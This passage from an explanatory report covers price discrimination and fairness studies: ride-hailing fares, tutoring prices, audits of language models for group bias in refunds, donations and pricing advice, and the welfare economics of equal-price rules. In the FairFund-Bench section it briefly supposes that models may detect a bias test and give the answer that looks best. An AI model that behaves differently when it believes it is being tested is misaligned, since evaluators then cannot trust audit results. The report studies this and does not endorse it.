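Princeton Review replied that its prices followed its costs and the competition in each market, and that tutors usually lived near their students even when they taught online. It added that journalists and Democratic voters would also turn out to pay more, since they too concentrate in the higher-priced markets. The company did not dispute the ratio, and its explanation of the mechanism is persuasive. It charged the same price throughout New York City, including Flushing and the mostly white Upper East Side, so it was evidently not adjusting prices to the ethnic makeup of each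 neighborhood. But it did not give the figures needed to judge whether the difference in tutors' pay was large enough to justify a gap of $1,800.

In *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2020), the legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests another possible explanation for the prices. The company may have tested prices in different areas and kept them high where people continued to buy. This is conjecture, but it shows how a seller interested only in profit could end up charging one ethnic group more, much as a grocer could after testing egg prices at random.

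The finding is now historical. In *Revisiting Price Discrimination at the Princeton Review* (2019), Sweeney found that the original study could not be repeated in the same way, because the website seemed to guess a visitor's location from the IP address. She also saw different prices for one service in two browsers on the same computer, but could not say why. The paper proposes a new study and reports no new comparison between groups.

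### Ride fares across Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips to the city, which publishes the records without names. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. They removed shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million. For each census tract, an area of about 1,200 to 8,000 people, they calculated the average fare per mile and compared it with the makeup of the tract's population.

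Fares were higher in neighborhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty, younger residents and more education. Pandey and Caliskan measure each link with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread. Ignoring the sign, *d* was 0.32 for race, 0.28 for poverty, 0.69 for age and 0.24 for education. If fares follow bell curves, then about 59 percent of the time, a neighborhood with more non-white residents has a higher average fare than one with fewer. A neighborhood with younger residents has a higher average fare than one with older residents about 69 percent of the time.

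The pattern is real but moderate, and disadvantage alone does not explain it, since highly educated neighborhoods also had higher fares. GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods* reports Caliskan's explanation that speed and demand affected prices most, while a neighborhood's makeup had a smaller but statistically significant effect.

Fare per mile can also mislead. If every ride costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a 2-mile ride costs $3 a mile and a 10-mile ride costs $1.80 a mile. Neighborhoods where people mostly take short trips, perhaps to the nearest train station, will look expensive even though everyone pays the same rates. The published records add some noise because the city rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 and times to the nearest 15 minutes.

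Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" for relying on neighborhood demographics, according to Consumer Reports. But Pandey and Caliskan make a claim about neighborhoods, and the census is the right source for that. They say that one cannot infer a rider's demographics from the pickup location. Lyft's objection would be decisive against a claim that Black riders pay more than white riders for the same trip, but the study does not make that claim.

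Two later papers use Chicago's records without repeating the test. In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the apps overcharge compared with taxis. They trained a model on 81 million ride-hailing trips to predict a fare from distance, duration, starting time and location, and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost on the apps. The whole range of plausible app fares lay below the taxi fare for about 15 percent of the trips and above it for less than 1 percent. This gives no sign of general overcharging, but Liu and colleagues did not compare neighborhoods by race, and their model's typical error of $5.35 could have hidden a modest gap between neighborhoods if they had.

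Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, measured what passengers paid per hour of driving. They found a widening gap between the center and airports, where trips brought in more, and the outlying areas. Many of the city's poorer neighborhoods are outlying, but this doesn't necessarily reverse the earlier result, because one ride can cost more per mile than another and less per hour. A 4-mile ride that takes 20 minutes and costs $12 works out at $3 a mile and $36 an hour, while a 10-mile ride that takes 20 minutes and costs $20 works out at $2 a mile and $60 an hour. It is therefore unknown whether the pattern of 2018 and 2019 persists.

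### From neighborhoods to individuals

Pricing by neighborhood can produce a racial price gap even when the calculation doesn't use anyone's race. For example, a company might charge everyone $7,800 in the north of a city and $6,600 in the south. If each district has 1,000 residents, of whom 600 are Asian in the north and 200 in the south, Asian residents face an average price of $7,500 and other residents $7,000. Yet everyone within a district faces the same price, and an Asian family that moved south would immediately see the lower one. The prices alone can't show whether the company chose the districts because of who lives there.

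As with Amazon's delivery maps, these averages are for residents, who may differ from customers. If most people who buy tutoring in the north are not Asian, the gap among buyers could be much smaller than $500, or even reversed. In Chicago, riders leaving a mostly Black neighborhood on a Saturday night may be visitors who came for a concert.

Neighborhood data can also miss discrimination. If an app raised fares for some riders because of their race and lowered them for others in the same district, the district's average could stay the same. To catch this, an auditor has to compare what different people are charged for the same trip. Pandey and Caliskan describe an experiment in Boston and Seattle in which people requested Uber and Lyft rides and recorded waits and cancellations. Riders with African American names had more cancellations, and some waited up to 35 percent longer. This is evidence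 of how drivers and apps treated individuals, but it concerns service rather than fares. No published test has done the same for ride-hailing fares on a comparable scale, and none has for Delta's fares.

| Design | Unequal prices | Use of personal data | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people check one store at once (Instacart) | Yes, within that store | Only indirectly, by checking whether prices track recorded traits | Yes, if the gap is large and each group has enough participants |
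| Many people price one ride at nearly the same time (Uber and Lyft) | Yes, though timing may cause part of the gap | No, unless the company admits it, as with discounts | Possible with demographic data, but not reported |
| Prices by postcode matched to the census (Princeton Review) | Yes, between places | Location only | Yes, among residents, not among buyers |
| Trip records matched to the census (Chicago, 2018–19) | Yes, between places, if trips are comparable | No | Yes, among neighborhoods, not among riders |
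| Predicted app fares set against taxi fares (Chicago, 2023) | Only between the two services | No | No |
| Matched requests that differ in one trait, such as a name | Yes | Yes, for that trait | Catches unequal treatment of matched people, but misses gaps that come from location or past spending |

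## What do language models do when they decide?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, so it can respond to a written request, or prompt. Companies increasingly use these models to deal with customers, and a model that answers complaints may also decide who gets a refund. Researchers can change "a 30-year-old woman" to "a 70-year-old man" in the prompt, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the decision changes. They can repeat this test thousands of times, whereas outsiders can rarely send an airline or a retailer two customer records that differ only in these traits.

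### Seventy decisions by Claude

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind that later researchers have often copied. It examined Claude 2.0, then the current model of the AI company Anthropic, which ran the study. The researchers used a language model to generate situations in which somebody might ask for a decision about a person, and to write a paragraph for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. In one, the decision is whether to offer a job to a junior accountant who has excellent references but would need a lot of training. The researchers kept 70 of 96 paragraphs and made sure that "yes" was always the good outcome for the person described. Filling the blanks with nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each paragraph, or 9,450 prompts in total.

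A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could read off the probability p of "yes" directly. They converted it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The discrimination score of a trait is the average change in the log-odds of a "yes" compared with a white man of 60, the average age tested. A score of +1 raises a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 73 percent, a 10 percent chance to 23 percent and a 90 percent chance to 96 percent. The score uses log-odds because percentage points can make a strong preference look weak when the chance is already high. A person with a 95 percent chance can gain at most 5 points.

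Claude 2.0 was more likely to approve women, non-binary people and people who were not white than the 60-year-old white man, and less likely to approve people over 60 than younger ones. The pattern held for most of the 70 questions. When the prompts used a name that suggests race and sex, such as Jalen Washington, instead of stating them, the advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Both versions stated age as a number, and older people did worse in both. Emotional wording widened the gaps and a formal list of facts narrowed them, but neither reversed them.

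Adding a few sentences to the end of the prompt removed most of the effect. The most effective additions were a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics and an instruction to decide as if Claude had never seen those characteristics. They lowered the average score to about 0.15, which would move a 50 percent chance to 54 percent. The new decisions had a correlation of 0.92 with the old ones, so Claude had not started giving everyone the same answer.

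Several of the 70 questions are allocation decisions a company might make about a customer, such as whether to approve a refund or return, honor a warranty, deliver to an address, raise a credit limit or let a fan backstage. None involves a seat upgrade, a coupon or a place in a beta test. Backstage access comes closest because it is a scarce perk, but the prompt concerns one fan at a time, whereas an airline with 12 empty seats and 80 upgrade requests has to compare people.

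### Newer models and another language

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, removed the American references from the same 70 questions, translated them into Dutch and put 151,200 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The people in the prompts were 25, 45 or 65 years old, male or female, and from one of six backgrounds. Both models favored women, younger people and African Americans, much as Claude 2.0 had, but GPT-3.5 was less likely to approve people with a stated Turkish background than European Americans.

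The largest gap appeared when GPT-4o answered in Dutch. On the 10 of 70 questions where the average chance of "yes" lay between 5 and 95 percent, it was 19 percentage points more likely to approve African Americans than European Americans. Across all 70 the gap was 3.7 points, because the model's answers to the other 60 were so one-sided that the person's background could hardly change them. A shop might therefore see small gaps if it used a model for every refund request, most of them clear-cut, and much larger gaps if it used the model only for disputed requests.

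Extra instructions helped less than in Anthropic's test. The most effective version combined rules about equal treatment, an expert role and a step-by-step procedure, and it cut the gap between the most and least favored groups by 27 percent on average. The two studies measure the gap differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a company can't assume an instruction that works on one model will work as well on another.

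Tamkin and colleagues suspected that these preferences arose late in training, when developers adjust a model with human feedback and selected examples, and that efforts to counter racism and sexism had overshot. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found evidence for part of this in simulated hiring decisions for 177 occupations. They tested 29 models and could compare ten of them before and after the late stage of training. The early versions showed only small effects. Models that had completed the late stage chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In the ten matched pairs, the late stage made the advantage for women about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled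 candidates.

One model family in the study has public training data, and its safety examples contained about a third less material supporting equality for disabled people than similar material about gender. This shortage is a plausible but unproven cause of the penalty. Human employers have done worse in past experiments, giving disabled applicants 41 percent fewer positive responses. Hiring is a different task from handing out perks, but the finding matters here because neither the Anthropic test nor the Dutch one included disability. A company that checked its model only for race, sex and age could miss a group that the model treats worse.

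### Hidden profiles and the customer's own words

A customer-service model usually reads both the customer's message and a "system prompt" written by the company. Customers can't see the system prompt, which takes priority over their messages. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which text contains a personal trait. They asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as a waiting list for organ transplants. The trait, one of 50, described the person asking for the ranking, not the cases, so it should have made no difference.

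They measured the difference with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four cases form six pairs. If two neighbors swap, five pairs keep their order and one flips, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Rankings changed whether the trait was in the user's message or the system prompt, but in five of the six models they changed more when it was in the system prompt. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when a user's message mentioned being Black. When that information was in the system prompt, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and answered in an imitation of dialect. Hints about what the user likes, does and values usually changed the rankings more than an outright label did.

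A retailer would create similar conditions by putting a customer's loyalty profile in the system prompt, including guesses about income and education like those in Kroger's files. The experiment shows that irrelevant personal details can affect a ranking, and that these details may come from text the customer cannot check. It does not show that customers with such profiles would get worse coupons, because the person asking was never one of the people ranked.

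Customers also reveal something about themselves by how they write. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) takes real complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, and rewrites them in the styles of different kinds of people. When models chose a remedy for each complaint, they gave slightly more to those written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people. The task is close to an ordinary refund decision. The result for age is the opposite of Claude 2.0's, but a model can respond differently to a statement that someone is 80 than to writing that resembles an older person's.

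The gaps between styles were reliable but small. A larger problem was that rewording the same complaint often changed the decision about money, and who the writer appeared to be explained little of that variation. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style reduced some gaps, reversed others, and did not make individual decisions more stable. A customer with a valid claim might therefore lose more because of an unlucky choice of words than because of their group.

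### Dividing $10,000

Charity is a useful comparison for scarce perks because money given to one person can't go to another. For *FairFund-Bench* (July 2026), Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on appeals from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Names signaled one of four races and one of two sexes. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

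The direction of the gaps depended on whether the models rated applicants individually or ranked them. In individual ratings, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than white applicants. In rankings, Asian applicants came an average of 0.07 places behind white applicants, and Black applicants did about as well as white applicants. All of these effects are tiny, but the difference between the two tasks helps explain why earlier tests of the same models had reached opposite conclusions.

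For the division of money, Lukk compared two kinds of prompt. In the visible version, the requests differed only in the names. In the disguised version, each name came with a different hardship, and Lukk rotated the combinations so that each group had each hardship equally often across the test.

| Trait that varied | Prompt | Equal splits (median model) | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
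| Race | Visible | 100% | $36 |
| Race | Disguised | 2% | $121 |
| Sex | Visible | 100% | $25 |
| Sex | Disguised | 28% | $102 |

If four people share the money, an equal share is $2,500, and $121 is about 5 percent of that. The reason for the hardship mattered much more than the name. People who lost money through no fault of their own received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused their hardship.

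Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect a test and give the answer that looks best. They may have seen many similar bias tests in training. Or they may be right, because people whose requests are identical deserve the same amount. Under any of these explanations, the visible test understates the gaps that appear in more realistic prompts. An airline that asked a model to rank passengers would not give it two identical records with different names. The model might have to choose between a couple on their honeymoon and a sales manager with a bad back. When there is no obvious answer, a slight preference for certain names could decide the ranking, and a test with identical records would not detect that preference.

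The increase from $36 to $121 probably overstates the difference, however. These figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation can only add to them. There is a lot of random variation when comparing different hardships and none in equal splits.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, challenge the wider lesson. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The method did detect artificial gaps that they planted in the data, so it was capable of finding differences. When they returned to the charity requests, their results pointed in the same direction as Lukk's, which suggests that the reversal between rating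 and ranking is real there but does not extend to other subjects.

Vohra and Ravikiran's most useful addition was to test otherwise identical applications that differed only in a hobby. The models gave these a tie, as they did when the only difference was race. Lukk had noted that models rarely split the money equally when the requests differed in the cause of the hardship, and took this as a sign that equal splitting was specific to race and sex. But the cause of a hardship is a reason to give more or less, while a hobby is not. The tie over hobbies therefore makes the third explanation, that models treat equal cases equally, more plausible. It does not rule out gaps when the comparison is disguised, because the comparison is visible when applications differ only in a name. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first helped candidates as much as any group effect they measured,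 so a company that lists its customers for a model from oldest account to newest could favor older accounts by accident.

### Advice about prices and pay

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), a study from India, comes closest to directly testing whether models set prices by customer identity. It uses 39,150 prompts in which technology workers ask for advice about money, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The prompts vary a label, drawn from a set of 87, for caste, religion, region, gender, disability or place of residence. In most of them the label describes the person asking, who wants to know what salary, raise or fee to expect. In 3,132 of them it describes a customer. In these, a freelance developer asks how much to charge the client for a website, an app or search-engine work.

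Models often recommended a higher price for a customer from a big city than for one from a village, for the same work by the same freelance developer. This is personalized pricing based on a group label, and it favored the group that probably has less money, as a student discount does. The developer had not asked for a price based on the customer's origin, and might not notice that the model had supplied one.

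Across all the prompts and nine models, the answers to two otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2 percent on average. Nair and colleagues divide the difference between two answers by the average of the two, so advice to charge 100 rupees in one case and 122.50 in the other would be a gap of 20.2 percent. The average gap was smallest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 8.1 percent, and largest for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, at 37.9 percent.

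These figures leave out direction, so a 20 percent gap doesn't mean that one group gets 20 percent less than another. A model that gives a Hindu customer the higher number in one prompt and a Muslim customer the higher number in the next shows a large gap without favoring either. Nair and colleagues measured consistency with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the order of the groups is random from prompt to prompt and 1 if it never changes. Model averages ran from about 0.11 to 0.34. DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had the largest gaps and the least consistent order, and rephrasing the question changed which groups got higher figures. Part of their gap is therefore instability of the kind seen in the complaints. Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller gap, 12 percent, but the most consistent order, which is more worrying for a group near the bottom. The clearest pattern by group was that several models gave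 lower figures when the prompt mentioned an intellectual disability.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports that, in two large tests, four models consistently advised men to ask for higher salaries than equally qualified women. The models also steered women toward flexibility and well-being, and men toward pay and promotion. These tests covered job advice, but the same pattern could appear when a customer asks a model how hard to push for a discount. How hard the customer pushes matters a great deal when the seller is also a model.

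### When the seller is a model

Haggling is an old way to charge each person a different price, because the seller learns what a buyer will pay from how the buyer reacts to offers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain with one another in 15,000 negotiations over items such as those on Craigslist and Amazon. Each seller had a secret minimum price and each buyer a secret maximum. In about two-thirds of the negotiations, the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both.

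The most successful seller, OpenAI's o3, opened at about three times its minimum price and then came down quickly enough to close 96 percent of the possible deals. Its earnings depended on the buyer. It captured 88.4 percent of the difference between its own secret minimum and the buyer's secret maximum against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, but 67.7 percent against another copy of o3. On an item with a minimum of $60 and a buyer willing to pay $100, those shares correspond to prices of about $95 and $87.

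The two buyers in that example have the same maximum, so the $8 difference reflects how they bargained, not how much they valued the item. Bergemann and colleagues did not give the buyers a race, sex or age, so the experiment did not test for gaps between groups. But a gap would appear if groups bargained differently. Suppose 60 percent of customers in group A and 30 percent in group B bargain hard and pay $87, and the rest pay $95. Group A then pays $90.20 on average and group B pays $92.60. The seller has used no protected characteristic, and an auditor who sent it the same messages under different names would find no difference in price.

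Some groups might get better deals than others because of experience, confidence or language, or because they have better software to bargain for them. At the time of the experiments, o3 cost about three times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash for the same amount of output. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models over supply contracts. How patient the prompt told a model to be accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. Changing that instruction is free, but the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a customer would have to know which to choose. A company could also tell its own model to be more patient with some customer segments than with others, and customers would not see the instruction.

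Weak sellers also lose money to pushy buyers. When no mutually acceptable price existed, GPT-4.1 still agreed to sell below its minimum in 11.5 percent of its negotiations with o3. A shop that let such a model set discounts would reward persistence, and customers who think haggling is rude would pay more.

Models can also set individual prices without any conversation. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Visa had 11 models act as merchants who made separate offers to 24 simulated customers over repeated rounds. After each won or lost sale, the model wrote a note about what that customer seemed to value and used it for the next offer. Profit depended mostly on how much the model charged when it won a sale, and less on how many sales it won. The best model earned less than a third of what a merchant with perfect knowledge could have made.

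Midway through the experiment, half the customers changed their preferences without notice. Some models that had learned fastest before the change were among the slowest to adapt. A real customer who loses a job could face a similar delay, with prices still based on last year's habits. Ahmed and colleagues gave customers neutral labels so that the models could not fall back on stereotypes. This makes pricing skill easier to measure, but the experiment can't show whether models would charge some groups more.

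### From prompts to upgrade lists

Delta's upgrade list and a retailer's coupon model rank or score purchase records rather than reading a paragraph about a person and answering yes or no. The gaps they produce between groups therefore come mainly from differences in past spending, which a prompt test with identical spending records would leave out.

Suppose the software company with 500 test places, where group B makes up 30 percent of the volunteers, has a language model read the applications. Suppose also that the model's decisions are even-handed apart from a score of −0.15 against group B, the level that remained after the best instructions in Anthropic's test. Group B would get about 135 places instead of the 150 it could expect from a lottery. In the earlier example, ranking the volunteers by spending left group B with 20. Fifteen people would have a real complaint about the model,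 but the choice of what to reward would matter far more.

Even that calculation assumes that a small change in the probability of "yes" changes decisions proportionally. A company that always takes the more likely answer will approve a customer at either 80 or 83 percent, but a shift from 49 to 52 percent turns a refusal into an approval. Researchers who report only probabilities can therefore overstate the effect on clear cases and understate it on close ones.

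Hypothetical prompts are most informative for decisions in which a model reads free text about a customer, as with refund requests, complaints, applications for early access and haggling. They can show, before any customer is affected, that the model reacts to a name or a stated age, and whether an added instruction helps. They are less reliable for estimating how large the effect would be in practice. Tamkin and colleagues used short paragraphs without the long files and back-and-forth that real decisions involve, left out income, health and religion, and did not test how staff would use the model's answer. They concluded that a good result on their test was not enough to justify using a model for high-risk decisions.

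A test closer to how companies give out perks would give a model the company's actual instructions and realistic customer histories, including real differences in spending between groups, and ask it to choose a fixed number of recipients. None of the experiments described here did that for a seat upgrade, a coupon or a beta test.

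## Who gains and loses when groups must be priced alike?

A seller that must charge two groups the same price looks for the single price that earns it the most. That price usually lies between the two old ones, so one group pays less than before and the other, which can be the poorer group, pays more.

### One price in place of two

Suppose a product costs the seller $20 to supply and has two groups of customers of equal size. Willingness to pay, or "value" for short, ranges evenly from $0 to $100 in group A and from $0 to $80 in group B. At a price p, the share of a group that buys is 1 − p/m, where m is the group's highest value. The seller's average profit per member is therefore

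(p − 20) × (1 − p/m)

This profit is zero at a price of $20, which only covers the cost, and at m, where nobody buys. The curve between these prices is symmetrical, so profit peaks halfway, at $60 for group A and $50 for group B. At those prices, 40 percent of A and 37.5 percent of B buy.

Consumer surplus is a customer's value minus the price, or zero for those who don't buy. The buyers in A have values between $60 and $100, so they gain $20 on average. Since 40% of the group buys, the average surplus across everyone in A is 0.4 × $20, or $8.00 a person. In B, 37.5% buy and gain $15 on average, so the surplus is 0.375 × $15, or about $5.60 a person.

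If the seller has to choose one price, it adds up the profit from both groups:

(p − 20) × (2 − p/100 − p/80)

This expression is zero at $20 and at about $88.90, and the halfway point is about $54.40. At that price, 45.6 percent of A buy and gain about $22.80 each, so A's average surplus rises to $10.40. Only 31.9 percent of B buy and gain about $12.80 each, so B's average surplus falls to $4.10.

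Both policies produce the same number of sales, an average of 77.5 per group of 100 people. The single price shuts out people in B who value the product at $50 to $54.40 and brings in people in A who value it at $54.40 to $60. Because the new buyers value it more than those shut out, the combined gain of the seller and customers rises slightly, by 28 cents for every two people. Pigou found the same pattern for straight-line demand, provided that the seller still serves both groups at the single price.

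If B is a protected group with less money, the rule makes its members worse off. If A is the protected group, and its members would otherwise pay more because they have fewer places to shop, the rule helps them.

### How sorting customers can help or hurt them

A seller with good data can sort its customers into many more than two groups. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) found three limits on what such sorting can do when there is only one seller. Customers as a group cannot end up worse off than if they had bought nothing, because nobody has to buy. The seller cannot earn less than it would with its best single price, because it could always ignore the sorting. And the two sides together cannot gain more than the product is worth to customers above its cost. For any division of the gains within those limits, some way of sorting customers produces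 it.

Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and has 90 customers, of whom 30 value it at $10, 30 at $20 and 30 at $30. The most profitable single price is $20. Sixty people buy, the seller earns $1,200, and the customers' surplus is $300. Now the seller receives data that sort the customers into three segments.

| Segment | Customers at $10 | Customers at $20 | Customers at $30 | Prices that earn the most |
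|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 | $10, $20 or $30 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | $20 or $30 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 0 | $20 |

The seller earns $1,200 in total whichever of these prices it picks. If it picks the lowest one in each segment, all 90 people buy and their surplus doubles to $600. If it picks the highest, only 45 buy and their surplus is zero.

A real seller is unlikely to end up with these segments, because it would sort customers to raise its profit. An earlier version of the paper (2013) mentions a more plausible case, in which an internet company holds the data and wants to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. The theorem mainly shows that there is no general answer to whether personal prices help or hurt customers as a whole, because the effect depends on how a particular company sorts them.

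Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, measured this at ZipRecruiter, a website that businesses use to find staff, normally for $99 a month. In September 2015 the site showed randomly chosen prices to 7,866 new business customers, and Dubé and Misra used their responses to estimate how sensitive different kinds of business were to price. They calculated that the most profitable single price, $327, would raise profit per customer by 55 percent. Personal prices would raise it by a further 19 percent, to 86 percent above the level at $99.

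The personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292 and were below the single price of $327 for 63 percent of the businesses. Total consumer surplus was still 25 percent lower than with the single price, because some of the other businesses faced very large increases. When Dubé and Misra capped the personal prices at $499, the highest price the managers would consider, the loss of surplus shrank to 2 percent and the company still earned about 8 percent more than at $327.

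A second experiment that autumn tested the prediction on more than 5,000 new customers. ZipRecruiter earned $22.57 per customer at $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with personal prices of up to $499. Revenue per customer was clearly higher with personal prices than at $99. The smaller gain over the $249 price narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

Whether most customers "gained" depends on which price is used for comparison. Every personal price in the original calculation was above the $99 that new customers had been paying. ZipRecruiter chose a price of $249 rather than $327, and compared with $249, the capped personal prices reduced total surplus by 11 percent. Small companies and those hiring part-time staff were the most likely to get a price below $327, while companies that offered their employees many benefits tended to pay more. The customers were businesses,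 so the experiment provides no evidence about gaps by race, sex or age.

Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare* describes a similar pattern for ride-hailing, based on a model of riders' choices. Personalized prices would raise the platform's profit by about 8 percent and lower riders' total surplus by 2 to 3 percent, though 62.5 percent of riders would be better off. The losses would fall on riders who care more about waiting time than about price.

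Total customer surplus counts a dollar gained by a struggling firm the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. Dubé and Misra also used averages that give more weight to customers with little surplus. By those measures, uncapped personal prices were better for customers than a uniform price of $327, by 1 percent or 39 percent depending on the extra weight given.

Dubé and Misra also recalculated the personal prices for 62 combinations of six kinds of customer data. Every combination left customers with less total surplus than the single price did, and some combinations with fewer kinds of data left them with less than using all six kinds did. A rule that removes a data field can therefore leave customers as a whole worse off.

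### Equal prices, equal access or equal surplus

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, define four gaps that a fairness rule could close:

price gap = |price for A − price for B|

access gap = |share of A that buys − share of B that buys|

surplus gap = |average surplus in A − average surplus in B|

non-buyer gap = |average value of non-buyers in A − average value of non-buyers in B|

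The non-buyer gap is the least familiar. It is large if non-buyers in one group wanted the product much more than non-buyers in the other.

The table applies three of these conditions to the opening example, with a cost of $20 and highest values of $100 and $80. In each row, the seller chooses the most profitable prices that the rule allows. The last two columns give combined figures for one average customer from each group.

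| Rule | Price, A and B | Share buying, A and B | Average surplus, A and B | Profit | Profit plus surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60.00 and $50.00 | 40% and 37.5% | $8.00 and $5.60 | $27.25 | $40.88 |
| Equal prices | $54.40 for both | 46% and 32% | $10.40 and $4.10 | $26.69 | $41.15 |
| Equal access | $61.10 and $48.90 | 39% for both | $7.60 and $6.00 | $27.22 | $40.83 |
| Equal surplus | $63.20 and $47.10 | 37% and 41% | $6.80 for both | $27.04 | $40.56 |

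Equal prices and equal access conflict here. The seller already charges group B less than group A, but B still buys slightly less often, so the seller can equalize access only by widening the price gap. Equalizing surplus widens the gap further, and B then buys more often than A. Group A does best under equal prices and group B under equal surplus, so the two groups can both ask for fairness but mean different rules.

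Cohen and colleagues prove that no price or pair of prices can close all four gaps if the average values of the groups differ. The proof needs one identity. A group's average value equals

(share not buying × non-buyers' average value) + (share buying × price) + average surplus

If two groups have the same price, share of buyers, surplus and average value among non-buyers, their overall average values must also be equal. In the example, the groups' average values are $50 and $40, so they must differ on at least one of the four measures. When values are spread evenly from zero, the only two measures a seller can equalize together while still selling to both groups are price and average value among non-buyers.

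Equal prices hurt B only slightly in the example because the groups were fairly similar. Suppose instead that values in B run only from $0 to $40. Without a rule, the seller charges A $60 and B $30, and earns an average of $18.50 in total from one customer in each group. Under a single price, it earns at most $12.07 if it keeps both groups, by charging about $38.60. It earns $16 if it charges $60 and loses all of B, so it chooses that price. A pays the same as before, B buys nothing, and the seller earns $2.50 less.

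A weaker rule can avoid this. If the law allowed a price gap of just over $11.30, the seller would charge A about $47 and B about $35, and the combined gain of the seller and both groups would rise from $27.75 to about $30.50. If the law allowed only a slightly smaller gap, the seller would abandon B and the combined gain would fall to $24. Cohen and colleagues show that in their model, whenever the seller has a reason to abandon a group, the limits that give the best and worst results for society are always next to each other. A regulator would therefore need to know a lot about demand to choose the right limit. Even the best limit does not help group B in this example, since its price rises from $30 to $35.

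### Same treatment and equal averages

So far, everyone within a group has paid the same price. When prices also depend on other facts about the customer, "equal prices" can mean several things. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, write some of these meanings as formulas. Let P be the price a customer sees, x the customer's other recorded features, G the group, and D 1 if the customer buys and 0 if not. E stands for an average.

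Equal average prices: E[P | G = A] = E[P | G = B]

Same price for the same features: p(x, A) = p(x, B)

Equal access: E[D | G = A] = E[D | G = B]

A stricter version of the condition on averages, which they call price parity, requires each group to have the same share of people at every price.

As the tutoring prices by district showed, charging the same price to customers with the same features does not always equalize the groups' average prices. Suppose an online shop charges $10 to customers who live near a rival store and $12 to everyone else, and 70 percent of group A but only 40 percent of group B live near one. The average price is then $10.60 for A and $11.20 for B. The shop could equalize the averages by charging $11 to members of B who have no rival store nearby. But that would be disparate treatment, because a member of A would pay $12 while a neighbor who differs only in group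 would pay $11.

The alternative is to equalize the averages without using the group field, but Kallus and Zhou show that the seller then earns less revenue than if it could use the field. Customers can lose too. In a special case where people with the same features respond to prices the same way regardless of group, every member of one group, and sometimes some members of the other, would pay less if the seller could use the group field.

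They also propose comparing prices separately among buyers and among non-buyers, since non-buyers don't pay the price. For discounts, the comparison could cover only people who buy because of the discount. This would allow a larger average coupon for one group if more of its members needed a coupon to buy, though a company can only estimate which customers those are.

For insurance and loans, Kallus and Zhou favor charging the same price to customers with the same features, because each customer's expected cost is a legitimate factor in the price. For ordinary consumer goods, they favor equal average prices across groups. They consider access important in every market. Personalized prices can improve access, for example when a vaccine seller charges more to people who can afford it and less to those who would otherwise go without.

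### Pricing customers in pairs

Strack and Yang apply the strict condition on distributions to a seller that knows exactly what each customer would pay and can set a personal price for each. Without the condition, the seller would leave every customer with zero surplus. The condition requires the two groups to face the same distribution of prices among customers who cost the same to serve.

If every price goes to the same share of both groups, the seller can match each member of A with a member of B who faces the same price. It also works in reverse, because any matching with one price per pair satisfies the rule. The seller's task is therefore to choose the pairs and then price each one. When the groups are equal in size and the product costs nothing to supply, a pair earns the seller whichever of these is larger:

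2 × the lower value, or 1 × the higher value

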